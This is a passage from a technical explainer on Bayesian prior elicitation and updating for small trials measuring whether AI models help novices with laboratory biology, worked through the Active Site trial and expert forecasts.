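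It is unclear how much discussion improves accuracy. In another experiment, Bojke and colleagues showed participants a summary of a group's estimates and let them revise their own. Those who revised were no more or less accurate than those who did not. This counts against elaborate Delphi studies, although the experiment had standardised what the participants knew. Experts with different knowledge, such as a cell biologist and someone who studies chatbot use, would have more to teach each other.

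Delay is a more certain drawback. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. Several new AI models may appear in that time. The workload can also be heavy. In the cybersecurity study, each expert had to make about 50 estimates for a single attack scenario, giving a range and reasons for each. A team planning a ten-person pilot would therefore do better with a few questions, one discussion and one revision.

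### Weighting experts by performance

All of these protocols can give a confident but inaccurate expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke's classical model addresses this by adding questions with known answers, called seed questions, and giving more weight to the experts who do well on them. Each expert's weight is the product of a calibration score and an information score. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were accurate would miss at least as badly. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, which keeps experts from earning a high weight by giving uselessly wide ones. Experts with very poor calibration can receive no weight.

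A simplified calibration score shows how sharply experts' weights can differ. Suppose each expert gives 90% ranges for ten seed questions and is scored by the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss at least as many answers. That probability is 65% for one miss, 26% for two, and only 0.16% for five. If their ranges are equally narrow, an expert with one miss therefore receives about 400 times the weight of an expert with five. Luck also matters, since a second miss more than halves an expert's weight.

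The harder problem for uplift is finding seed questions. Good ones would cover trials that resemble the new one and whose results the experts have not seen, but few such trials exist. Questions about general laboratory practice are easier to write, but someone who knows how often beginners contaminate a cell culture may still misjudge how much a chatbot helps. Bojke and colleagues doubt that analysts could generate useful performance scores even in health care, and recommend weighting experts equally. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) treats SHELF's extra demands as a trade-off for a potentially more accurate prior and for the reasoning that emerges at the meeting. Until more uplift trials exist, seed questions are probably more useful for training experts than for ranking them.

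### Combining the curves

If the experts don't agree on a single distribution, the analyst has to combine their distributions mathematically. Suppose three experts have normal priors for the log odds ratio, each with a standard deviation of 0.4, and their means are 0, 0.7 and 1.4 (odds ratios of about 1, 2 and 4).

Linear pooling averages the heights of the three curves. The variance of the result is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means:

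0.4² + [(0 − 0.7)² + (0.7 − 0.7)² + (1.4 − 0.7)²] / 3 = 0.16 + 0.33 = 0.49

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.70. Logarithmic pooling instead takes a geometric average, raising each curve to the power of one third and multiplying the results. When the experts' standard deviations are equal, this gives a normal distribution with the average of their means and the same standard deviation as each expert, 0.40. An analyst who treats the experts as independent evidence multiplies the curves without raising them to a power. The precisions (one divided by each variance) then add up to 3 / 0.16, or 18.75, and the standard deviation falls to 0.23.

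| Pooling rule | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% range for the odds ratio | Probability that AI lowers success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.56 to 7.2 | 18% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.92 to 4.4 | 4% |
| Independent evidence | 0.7 | 0.23 | 1.3 to 3.2 | 0.1% |

The same three opinions can therefore leave serious doubt about whether AI helps, or almost none. The terminology can also cause confusion. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) uses "logarithmic pool" for the full-strength version, so an analyst should always report the weights as well as the name of the rule.

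Treating experts as independent would be right if each had run a separate trial and knew nothing else. Experts on AI uplift have mostly read the same few studies and tried the same chatbots. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of K experts with equal standard deviations s has this variance:

variance of the average = s² × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

For these three experts, the standard deviation is 0.23 when ρ is 0, 0.33 when ρ is 0.5, and 0.40 when ρ is 1. Moderate overlap in their sources therefore removes more than half of the apparent gain in precision.

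Logarithmic pooling corresponds to a correlation of 1, which would suit experts who share all their sources and reach similar conclusions. Here the outer two experts are 3.5 standard deviations apart. Disagreement this large would occur only about 5% of the time even among well-calibrated experts with entirely separate evidence, and experts with the same evidence ought to disagree less. Someone is probably overconfident or has understood the question differently. The standard deviation from logarithmic pooling doesn't reflect this disagreement, and would be 0.40 even if the means were 0, 7 and 14.

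Linear pooling is the most defensible default because it preserves the experts' disagreement in the prior. Bojke and colleagues recommend it with equal weights, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also combined its experts' answers as a mixture. Its weakness is that ten experts with separate evidence and identical distributions produce the same prior as one of them alone, which is too wide. For a small uplift study, a prior that is too wide is usually safer than one so narrow that the trial can hardly change it.

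Sometimes no single curve represents the group well. Penn measures the overlap between two experts' distributions with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical curves. When the overlap is low, Penn suggests reporting the disagreement separately. In the example, neighbouring experts have a coefficient of 0.68, but the two outermost experts have a coefficient of 0.22. The analyst should therefore publish the three priors alongside the pooled one.

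### Asking about imagined results

Quantiles and counters both require experts to put numbers on their own uncertainty, which many people find hard. *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments* (Ouyang, Eng and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs only best guesses. Experts imagine several possible trial results and say what they would believe after seeing each one. The analyst then works backwards to the prior that best explains their answers.

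How far an expert moves towards an imagined result reveals how uncertain they were. Take the expert whose best guess was an odds ratio of 2, and imagine a trial in which 6 of 20 people succeed in each arm. The observed log odds ratio is 0, with a sampling variance of about 0.48. If the expert would then estimate an odds ratio of 1.5, the log estimate has fallen from 0.69 to 0.41, so 58% of it still comes from the prior. This share is the prior weight, w, and it implies a variance for the prior:

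prior variance = sampling variance × (1 − w) / w = 0.48 × 0.42 / 0.58 = 0.35

The implied standard deviation is 0.59, close to the 0.56 from the expert's quantiles. If the expert instead lowered their estimate to an odds ratio of 1.1, the prior weight would be only 14% and the implied standard deviation about 1.7. The expert would then be abandoning most of their opinion after seeing 40 people, despite having claimed to be 90% sure of a range from 0.8 to 5.

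Ouyang and colleagues call this a failure of prior-posterior coherence, meaning that the posterior from Bayes' rule differs from what the expert would believe after seeing the data. Ordinary elicitation never checks for it, so an expert could approve a prior and then reject the correctly updated posterior.

They tested the method with ten clinicians connected to stroke rehabilitation, who estimated how much patients' average distance in a six-minute walking test would change over a year under usual care. Each clinician gave one estimate with no data and then one for each of 15 imagined results, which combined samples of 10, 30 or 100 patients with changes ranging from a 30-metre loss to a 30-metre gain. The typical gap between a clinician's answers and those implied by the best-fitting prior ranged from 1.2 to 21.7 metres. The clinician with the largest gap had apparently misunderstood the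 task.

Seven clinicians revised their answers after written feedback. Of the five who had started with gaps of about 6 metres or more, four reduced them to below 4 metres. Some clinicians said they felt pressure to change their answers, so part of the improvement may reflect compliance. One became perfectly coherent by answering that the change would be zero whatever the data showed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that coherence is necessary but not sufficient for a credible prior.

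Their method also assumes that the conclusions an expert draws from imagined trials are a better guide than the stated prior. But people may misjudge how much evidence 20 patients provide, so the prior could be sound and the intuitive update wrong. The method is therefore most useful as a check. An analyst could elicit quantiles, present two or three imagined trials, and discuss any large mismatch before the real results arrive.

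### Language models as experts

Human experts are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried asking language models for priors instead. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 178 statistics from health, employment and finance data, such as the average weight of a particular group of patients. The priors were about as accurate as an estimate from five observations. Combined with five observations, a prior from OpenAI's o4-mini gave a better final estimate than a flat prior in about 70% of cases. With 30 observations on the health questions, the advantage had disappeared. Changing the elicitation method made little difference.

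The models' stated uncertainty is much less reliable. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, put 400 questions about population statistics to eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models were more accurate, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help. Hobor and colleagues then recalibrated the ranges by measuring how far the models missed on some of the questions and widening the ranges on the rest to match, which brought coverage close to 95% for most models. To do the same, an uplift team would need a stock of similar questions with known answers, so it would face the problem that limits Cooke's method. Riegler and Hellton (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, also found that many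 of the more informative priors from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were too confident.

Repeated answers from a language model are not independent expert judgments. Zou and Liu asked language models for priors on regression coefficients and found that the errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and models from two companies. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. By the formula for correlated experts, 20 answers, each with a standard deviation of 0.4 and with a correlation of 0.95 between them, justify a prior with a standard deviation of 0.39, whereas an analyst who treated them as independent would report 0.09. Most of the experiments used one of Google's smaller models, so the correlation between frontier models is less certain.

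Zou and Liu also compared the language models' priors with the best conventional ones on 18 further datasets, using 20 observations each time. The language model's estimates clearly improved predictions on six and made them more than 5% worse on four. Mixing the model's prior with a vaguer one, with weights set by the data, limited the worst loss to 7.5%.

Claims that language models can supply better priors for clinical trials call for caution. In *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025) used language models to set priors for the number of side effects among cancer patients. They conclude that these priors beat an established one and could match its performance using 80% of the data, but their results are less clear. Of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and settings, six scored worse than the established prior and one tied with it. The best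 combination's lead was smaller than the variation between test sets.

The tests closest to AI uplift come from cybersecurity. Lorenz and Fritz gave a language model five expert personas and asked it to predict how often AI agents would succeed on hacking benchmarks, given other agents' results. Predictions from two frontier models correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, but the stated ranges contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases. Simulated panels also agreed with human experts on most quantities in three earlier studies, but this is weaker evidence because nobody knows whether those experts were right.

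In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of human experts but predicted less uplift in quantities such as the number of attackers. They were also less uncertain, especially about more capable AI. If the same pattern held for laboratory uplift, using simulated experts would make the prior lower and narrower.

Language models can also translate an expert's words into a distribution, but the expert has to check the result. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model turned a "quite confident" belief about a coin into a prior with a 95% range of 21% to 79% for the chance of heads, which many people would call vague. Ordinary statistical software is a better choice for the Bayesian update. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models without reasoning gave contradictory probabilities and did not update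 them accurately.

A team that tries a language model's prior in an uplift trial should count all the model's answers as at most one expert, widen the model's ranges, and make sure its training data did not include the trial's results. It is safer to use the model to pilot the questions before human experts see them. Lorenz and Fritz traced one systematic gap between their simulated panel and human experts on ransomware to an ambiguity in the question. After they reworded the question and ran the panel again, the estimates became consistent.

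## Combining a normal prior with trial data

If an expert's prior for the log odds ratio is normal and the trial's estimate has roughly normal sampling error, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the trial's estimate, which an analyst can calculate by hand. The Active Site trial is a good example because forecasters predicted its main outcome in advance. It also illustrates where this shortcut needs care, since only nine of its 153 participants completed the core tasks.

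### The normal update

Let θ be the true log odds ratio. The prior for θ has mean m and standard deviation τ. The trial's estimate of θ is y, with standard error s. Leaving out constants that do not involve θ, the two curves are:

prior ∝ exp[−(θ − m)² / (2τ²)]

likelihood ∝ exp[−(y − θ)² / (2s²)]

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying the curves adds their exponents, and gathering the terms in θ gives:

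posterior ∝ exp{−½ [(1/τ² + 1/s²) θ² − 2 (m/τ² + y/s²) θ]}

An exponent of this form, with a negative θ² term and no higher power, always describes a normal curve. Completing the square gives the posterior's precision (one divided by its variance) and its mean:

posterior precision = 1/τ² + 1/s²

posterior mean = (m/τ² + y/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

The posterior precision is the sum of the prior and trial precisions, and the posterior mean is the average of m and y weighted by their precisions. Halving a trial's standard error therefore quadruples the weight of its estimate relative to the prior. An analyst can also use the posterior from one trial as the prior for the next, and the order of the trials does not affect the final posterior.

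The posterior precision depends on τ and s, but not on how far apart m and y are, so a narrow posterior is no evidence that the experts and the data agree. If experts expect a large benefit and the trial finds a large harm, the posterior is centered between the two estimates and is exactly as narrow as if they had agreed.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran its trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates. They were novices at laboratory work, but half were studying biology or a related science.

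An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A firewall blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, for the internet-only arm. Four people in that arm later admitted using AI occasionally, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

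Over eight weeks, participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a final exercise in measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no protocols, and staff gave them no technical help. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which arm each came from.

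The primary outcome in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* was completing all three core tasks. Five of the 76 participants with the internet alone did so, as did four of the 77 with AI. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The team calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. They acknowledge that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes in the AI arm would have raised the observed odds ratio from 0.78 to 1.2.

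The other outcomes look better for AI. The AI arm had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and grew cells about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored. That count is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, and the same people attempted every task.

DNA assembly was the exception, with slightly fewer successes in the AI arm. The team found that the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and also found frequent bad advice, according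 to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A prior for a newer model should therefore take into account how often that model still makes such errors.

### Updating the forecasts with the result

The odds of completing the core tasks were 4/73 with AI and 5/71 without. Their ratio is 0.78, so the observed log odds ratio is −0.25. Its standard error is the square root of 1/4 + 1/73 + 1/5 + 1/71, which is 0.69.

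For the prior, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of superforecasters and experts gives median predictions of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. These imply an odds ratio of 2.7, or a log odds ratio of 1.0. The survey's published results do not give a spread, so the example assumes a standard deviation of 0.5. This prior puts the odds ratio between 1.0 and 7.2 with 95% probability. The calculation is purely illustrative, since the trial's team did not use the forecasts in their analysis:

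prior precision = 1 / 0.5² = 4

data precision = 1 / 0.69² = 2.09

posterior precision = 4 + 2.09 = 6.09

posterior mean = (4 × 1.0 + 2.09 × −0.25) / 6.09 = 0.57

posterior standard deviation = 1 / √6.09 = 0.41

The posterior is centred on an odds ratio of 1.8, with a 95% credible interval from 0.8 to 3.9, and gives a 92% probability that AI helps. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI would be about 11%, with a 95% credible interval from 5% to 22%. Under a flat prior, which treats every log odds ratio as equally likely, the same data give only a 36% probability that AI helps.

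The confidence that AI helps comes entirely from the forecasters' prior, which has about two-thirds of the weight in the posterior mean. This weight also makes the posterior less sensitive to chance variation in the trial results. Two more successes in the AI arm would have moved the posterior mean only from 1.8 to 2.0.

For rare outcomes, precision depends mainly on the number of successes, which is why a $1.9 million trial carries less weight here than an expert's prior. The first-attempt results from the ten participants at Los Alamos have a precision of 0.48, nearly a quarter of the precision of Active Site's primary outcome, which comes from 15 times as many people. On cell culture, where 95 of the 153 participants succeeded, the Active Site trial has a precision of 8.8.

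### What the forecasts leave unsettled

A ratio of medians is not a median ratio. Suppose three forecasters predict the following success rates:

| Forecaster | Without AI | With AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 27% | 7.0 |
| B | 12% | 14% | 1.2 |
| C | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Median of the column | 12% | 27% | 1.6 |

The median predictions match those in the survey and imply an odds ratio of 2.7, but the median of the individual forecasters' odds ratios is only 1.6. A prior centred on 1.6, with the same spread, would give a posterior odds ratio of 1.2 and a 69% probability that AI helps. An analyst should therefore calculate each forecaster's odds ratio before summarising across forecasters, which requires the individual answers.

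Those answers could also replace the assumed standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute scored its respondents with a rule for quantile forecasts, so they must have given ranges as well as central values, but it has published only medians for the original trial. It gives quartiles for a 2026 repeat of the trial, where the median prediction for the AI arm is 7% and the middle half of the predictions run from 6% to 7.5%. These quartiles cannot replace the missing spread, because they appear to describe disagreement between forecasters rather than each forecaster's uncertainty, and because the forecasters already knew the 2025 result. Using their revised views as a prior for the 2025 data would count that data twice, though those views could inform a prior for the next trial.

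An analyst would also have to subtract sampling noise from the original ranges. With about 76 people per arm and success rates of 12% and 27%, the log odds ratio has a sampling variance of about 0.19. A forecaster whose belief about the true effect had a standard deviation of 0.5 should therefore have given a forecast with a standard deviation of about 0.66.

The simple update uses the odds ratio implied by the forecasts but ignores the forecasters' prediction that 12% would succeed without AI. To include that prediction, the analyst can also place a normal prior on the control arm's log odds, centred on 12% with a 95% range of 5% to 27%. Combining this prior with the observed 6.6% puts the baseline at about 9%. The AI arm's 5.2% is then further below the baseline, so the posterior odds ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.5, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 3.1. The probability that AI helps drops from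 92% to 84%.

This version treats experts' beliefs about the baseline and the effect as independent. That may be wrong, since an expert who learns that the tasks are harder than expected might also change their mind about how much a chatbot can help. The analyst would have to ask the experts whether their beliefs about the two are linked.

### When the normal approximation fails

The shortcut fails when an arm has no successes, because the log odds ratio and its standard error are infinite. A common correction adds half a success and half a failure to each arm. If none of the 77 people with AI had completed the core tasks, the corrected log odds ratio would be −2.48 with a standard error of 1.49, and the same forecast prior would give a posterior odds ratio of 1.9.

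This is absurd, because a worse result for AI has produced a slightly higher estimate of its benefit than the 1.8 estimated with four successes. The patch makes the standard error so large that the data lose most of their influence, and the posterior moves back towards the prior.

The remedy is to use the exact probability of the counts. If p₀ is the true success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it, the likelihood of the actual result is:

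likelihood ∝ p₀⁵ (1 − p₀)⁷¹ × p₁⁴ (1 − p₁)⁷³

The log odds of p₁ equal the log odds of p₀ plus the log odds ratio θ. This likelihood can handle zero counts, but it requires a prior for the baseline rate p₀ as well as for the effect θ.

An analyst who has no useful prior for the baseline can remove it by taking the total of nine successes as given. The probability that k of the nine were in the AI arm is then:

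P(k) ∝ C(77, k) × C(76, 9 − k) × exp(kθ)

Here C(77, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 77. When θ is zero, this is the distribution used in Fisher's exact test. Because so few participants had succeeded, the trial's team switched to that test from their registered one, which relies on the normal approximation, before learning who was in which arm.

With this likelihood and the forecast prior, zero successes in the AI arm would give an odds ratio of about 1.3 and a 74% probability that AI helps. For the actual result of four successes against five, the posterior has a mean of 0.58, a standard deviation of 0.41 and a 92% probability of a benefit, almost identical to the normal update. The approximation was accurate here even with only nine successes, but we couldn't have been sure of that without checking. The exact calculation takes less than a second, so there is little reason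 to skip it when either arm has fewer than about ten successes or failures.

For a single success rate, a beta prior can be updated exactly, and as easily as a normal prior. Its two parameters behave like counts of successes and failures, so the analyst adds the observed successes to the first and the observed failures to the second. A beta prior with parameters 6 and 44 has a mean of 12%. Adding the control arm's 5 successes and 71 failures gives parameters of 11 and 115 and a mean of 8.7%.

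Linear pooling usually produces a mixture of curves instead of a single normal distribution, so the analyst updates each expert's curve separately and reweights the experts by how well they predicted the data. The three experts in the earlier pooling example, who expected odds ratios of about 1, 2 and 4, start with equal weights. After the Active Site result, the expert who expected no effect has 61% of the weight and the one who expected an odds ratio of about 4 has 8%. The probability that AI helps falls from 82% to 62%. The same method works with beta distributions, which Penn uses in a synthetic cancer trial to combine two clinicians' priors for a drug's response rate.

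When a model has many unknowns, analysts use simulation instead of a formula. The simplest kind works as follows:

1. Draw a baseline and an effect at random from the prior.
2. Simulate a trial with 76 people in one arm and 77 in the other, using those values.
3. Keep the draw if the simulated trial has exactly five successes without AI and four with it, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat until there are several thousand draws to keep.

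The surviving draws are a sample from the posterior. Their average estimates the posterior mean, and the share with a positive effect estimates the probability that AI helps. The method is easy to understand but wasteful, since nearly every simulated trial fails to match. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this waste by moving between sets of values, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Course slides from NIBR, the research arm of the drug company Novartis, present this as the usual method in practice, using the free software Stan.

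The Active Site team used the same software family for their Bayesian models. They ran four chains of 2,000 steps and discarded the first half of each, which left 4,000 draws. If the draws were nearly independent, the simulation error in a probability of 92% would be less than half a percentage point, much smaller than the uncertainty about the effect itself.

### Partial pooling across tasks

The team had the same shortage of successes on the core sequence, but looked for extra information in the trial's other outcomes instead of expert opinion. An analyst with five tasks could estimate the effect on each one separately, but the estimates would be noisy. Merging all the results into one estimate would reduce the noise, but it assumes that AI helps equally with every task. Partial pooling is a compromise that assumes the effects differ between tasks but come from a common distribution, with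 mean μ and standard deviation σ.

The estimate for each task then follows the normal update, with μ in place of the prior mean m and σ in place of τ. Unlike m and τ, μ and σ are estimated from the task data. Noisy estimates move further towards the common mean than precise ones, and a small σ pulls all of them closer together.

The table below gives a simplified version for the Active Site tasks. It fixes σ at 0.3 and ignores that the same people attempted every task. The resulting common mean is an odds ratio of 1.39.

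| Task | Successes, internet only (of 76) | Successes with AI (of 77) | Odds ratio from this task alone | Odds ratio after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 59 | 63 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Cell culture | 42 | 53 | 1.79 | 1.55 |
| DNA assembly | 14 | 12 | 0.82 | 1.17 |
| Virus production | 9 | 14 | 1.65 | 1.46 |
| RNA measurement | 5 | 8 | 1.65 | 1.44 |

The estimate for DNA assembly changes the most, from an apparent harm to an apparent benefit, because AI users did better on the other four tasks. But the transcripts show that the models kept supplying wrong sequences for DNA assembly, which is a specific reason to expect less help there. Without any such evidence beyond the tasks' results, the change would be reasonable. Partial pooling requires a judgment that the tasks are similar enough to inform one another, but not an opinion about how large the effect is.

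Five tasks also provide little information about σ. Their odds ratios differ by no more than chance would produce, so the data are consistent with identical effects, which would make every entry in the last column about 1.4, and also with moderate variation. The prior for σ therefore affects how much the estimates are pooled, even when the analyst intends that prior to be weak.

The team's actual model analysed every participant's result on every task and included a term for each person's skill. This term is needed because the same people tended to succeed repeatedly, and a model without it would treat one talented participant's successes as several independent pieces of evidence. Only participants who had grown cells successfully could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and DNA assembly had completed the core sequence. If success at one had been unrelated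 to success at the other, about two people in each arm would have managed both, but five did in one arm and four in the other.

The team compared four models by how well each predicted data left out of the fitting, where higher scores are better. The two models that accounted for individual skill scored −309.0 with partial pooling across tasks and −310.8 without it, while the two that did not scored about −363 and −365. The data therefore strongly supported accounting for skill but only slightly supported pooling across tasks. All four models gave broadly similar estimates for a typical task, but their estimates for individual tasks differed more.

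For the core sequence, the chosen model estimated a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helps. For a typical task of this kind, including tasks outside the trial, the estimated risk ratio was 1.42, as given earlier, and the probability that AI helps was about 86%. The team concluded that the average benefit was probably modest and that effects above 2.6-fold were unlikely.

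The observed risk ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, so the model moved the estimate from below one to above it. This shift must come mainly from the other outcomes and the assumptions that connect them, because the model's weakly informative priors are unlikely to explain it. A normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation one, the default in the software by Gronau and colleagues, would change the odds ratio for the core sequence only from 0.78 to 0.84, and the probability of a benefit from 36% to 38%.

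At a baseline of 6.6%, the posterior built from the forecasts corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.7, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.3. It overlaps heavily with the team's estimate for the core sequence, but the two draw their extra information from different sources. The team's estimate uses only what participants did in the laboratory, so a reader who distrusts the forecasters can still accept it. A reader who thinks DNA assembly is a special case has more reason to doubt it.

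A future trial could use both sources by placing an elicited prior on μ, the average effect across tasks. The existing forecasts would need further work to serve as that prior, because they concern success at all three core tasks together. If AI raised the chance of success on each of three independent tasks by 20% in relative terms, it would raise the chance of completing all three by 73%. Experts supplying a prior for μ should therefore judge the effect on a single typical task, or on each task in turn.

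## When the prior decides the result

In the Active Site calculation, the prior built from forecasts turned a result slightly unfavourable to AI into a 92% probability that AI helps. In a smaller study, the same prior would decide the result almost by itself. An analyst can estimate the prior's influence before the trial begins, using the prior's width and the number of successes and failures the trial is likely to produce.

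### Prior weight and effective sample size

For a normal prior with standard deviation τ and a trial estimate with standard error s, the prior weight, or the prior's share of the posterior mean, is:

prior weight = s² / (s² + τ²)

The illustrative forecast prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 (τ² = 0.25). It has 66% of the weight in the posterior mean for Active Site's primary outcome, where s² is 0.48, and 89% for first-attempt success in the Los Alamos pilot, where the log odds ratio is 1.79 with a standard error of 1.44. The pilot data move the centre from an odds ratio of 2.7 to 3.0. If the pilot result had been reversed, with three successes in the control arm and one in the AI arm, the posterior would still be centred on an odds ratio of 2.0, with a 93% probability that AI helps.

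The effective sample size of a prior expresses the same thing as an amount of data. Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994), in *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, describe a prior as a number of events, such as deaths or successes. Their rule follows from the variance of the log odds ratio, which is the sum of one over each count of successes and failures. When successes are rare, the failures are so numerous that their terms nearly vanish. If m successes are split evenly between the arms, the variance is then about 1/(m/2) + 1/(m/2), or 4/m. A prior with variance v is therefore worth about this many successes:

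m = 4 / v

A prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 carries as much information as 16 successes, while Active Site observed nine. By this count the prior's share is 16/25, or 64%, close to the exact 66%. A standard deviation of 1 is equivalent to four successes and one of 0.25 to 64, so experts who halve their prior's standard deviation are claiming four times as much knowledge.

The rule fails when successes are common, because the failures then carry some of the uncertainty too. Four of the ten Los Alamos participants succeeded at the first attempt, and the rule would put the prior weight at 80% instead of 89%. A more general formula uses the expected success rates without AI (p₀) and with it (p₁) to find the number of participants at which the prior and the data have equal weight:

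n per arm = [1 / (p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1 / (p₁(1 − p₁))] / τ²

With success rates of 20% and 60%, this gives (6.25 + 4.17) / 0.25, or about 42 people per arm. With both rates near 6%, it gives about 142. So the same expert opinion carries as much weight as a trial of 84 people on a moderately difficult task, or 284 people on a very hard one. To give the data 80% of the weight, a team would need four times as many people, or about 167 and 567 per arm.

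For a single success rate with a beta prior, the prior's effective sample size is the sum of its two parameters. In the Active Site example, the beta prior with parameters 6 and 44 is equivalent to 50 participants. The control arm has 76 participants, so the prior gets 40% of the weight in estimating that arm's success rate.

Less regular priors have no single agreed effective sample size. Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, consider a prior made of two equally likely, separated normal curves, as might come from a panel split into two camps. Each curve alone is worth 25 observations. For the two together, one well-known method gives zero because it uses only the curvature of the prior at its mean, which lies in the flat stretch between the camps. Another gives 12.5. They propose a measure that gives 13.7, and defend it on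 the grounds that, unlike the older methods, it makes the expected effective sample size grow by exactly N after N new observations. An analyst who reports an effective sample size for a mixture should therefore name the method.

The amount of information in a prior also differs from its effect on a particular result, as *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (Jones, Trangucci and Chen, 2020) points out. With 66% of the weight, the forecast prior moved Active Site's log odds ratio from −0.25 to 0.57. If the trial had observed an odds ratio of 2.7, the same prior with the same weight would have narrowed the interval without moving the estimate. Jones and colleagues therefore condition their measures on the observed data, and accept that the values vary a great deal from one dataset to another. The prior weight is more useful for planning a trial, while the actual shift is more useful for reporting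 its results.

### Is such a posterior merely opinion?

Many scientists would object to publishing a posterior in which the prior has 89% of the weight, or even 66%. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. When data are scarce, most of the posterior comes from the prior.
2. An elicited prior is what a few experts happen to think.
3. What experts think is not evidence about what AI does for novices.
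4. The posterior is therefore mostly opinion, and an honest report would give the data alone.

The arithmetic behind the claim about scarce data is correct, but how much it matters depends on the question the posterior is used to answer. The forecast prior gives an 11% probability that AI multiplies the odds of success by more than five. After the Active Site result, that falls to 0.5%. A trial with a third of the weight can therefore nearly rule out the outcome that would worry officials most, while barely changing the experts' belief that AI provides some benefit. The Los Alamos pilot only moves the probability of a more than fivefold increase from 11% to 13%, so the resulting posterior is mostly expert opinion.

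Whether expert opinion counts as evidence depends on what it is based on. Neuenschwander and colleagues describe a trial of the drug secukinumab for a chronic inflammatory disease of the spine, in which 24 patients received the drug and only six received a placebo. Six were enough because eight earlier trials had shown how patients respond to a placebo, and the analysts put that knowledge into a prior. Few people would call that prior mere opinion. Someone who has taught hundreds of beginners to culture cells has comparable knowledge of their success rate without AI, though others can't check it as easily. Experts know much less about how a new AI model would change that rate.

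*Bayesian methods in HTA*, a review of methods for health technology assessment, says that subjective priors tend to be biased in predictable ways, and that the evidence behind a prior must be stated explicitly if anyone is to take it seriously. Gelman and colleagues add that experts may draw on a published literature that favours significant results, and on their own hopes. These are good reasons to distrust a narrow prior offered without justification, but not every strong prior.

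Any analysis that ends in a probability uses a prior as well as the data. A flat prior on the log odds ratio gives an odds ratio between 100 and 1,000 the same probability as one between 1 and 10. Applied to the Los Alamos pilot, which had ten participants, it yields a 36% probability that ChatGPT multiplies a novice's odds of success by more than ten. Hardly anyone believed that before the pilot or should believe it afterwards. The World Bank's *Bringing informative priors into your experiment* similarly argues that nobody who has carefully designed a programme to help firms export thinks it equally likely to stop all exports, have a modest effect, or create a batch of export superstars. Gelman and colleagues blame some failures to replicate published research on unrealistically weak assumptions, which allow implausibly large effects.

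The American drug industry's trade group argues that non-informative priors, such as flat ones, contain so few assumptions that there is less to justify and check, according to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance*. A conventional prior is also harder to manipulate than a panel of experts. But there are several conventions, and they imply different chances that AI helps. Before any data arrive, a prior that is flat on the log odds ratio gives AI a 50% chance of helping, whereas one that is flat on each arm's success rate gave it 93% in the example with a known baseline of 6.6%. This difference disappears in large trials but can decide the result in small ones. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), warns that when data are uninformative, a supposedly non-informative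 prior can put weight on values known to be unlikely and strongly affect the estimate.

A researcher can also publish only a confidence interval, which requires no prior. This is defensible, but officials must then rely on their own unstated priors to judge the plausibility of values near the top of a range from 0.35 to 100.

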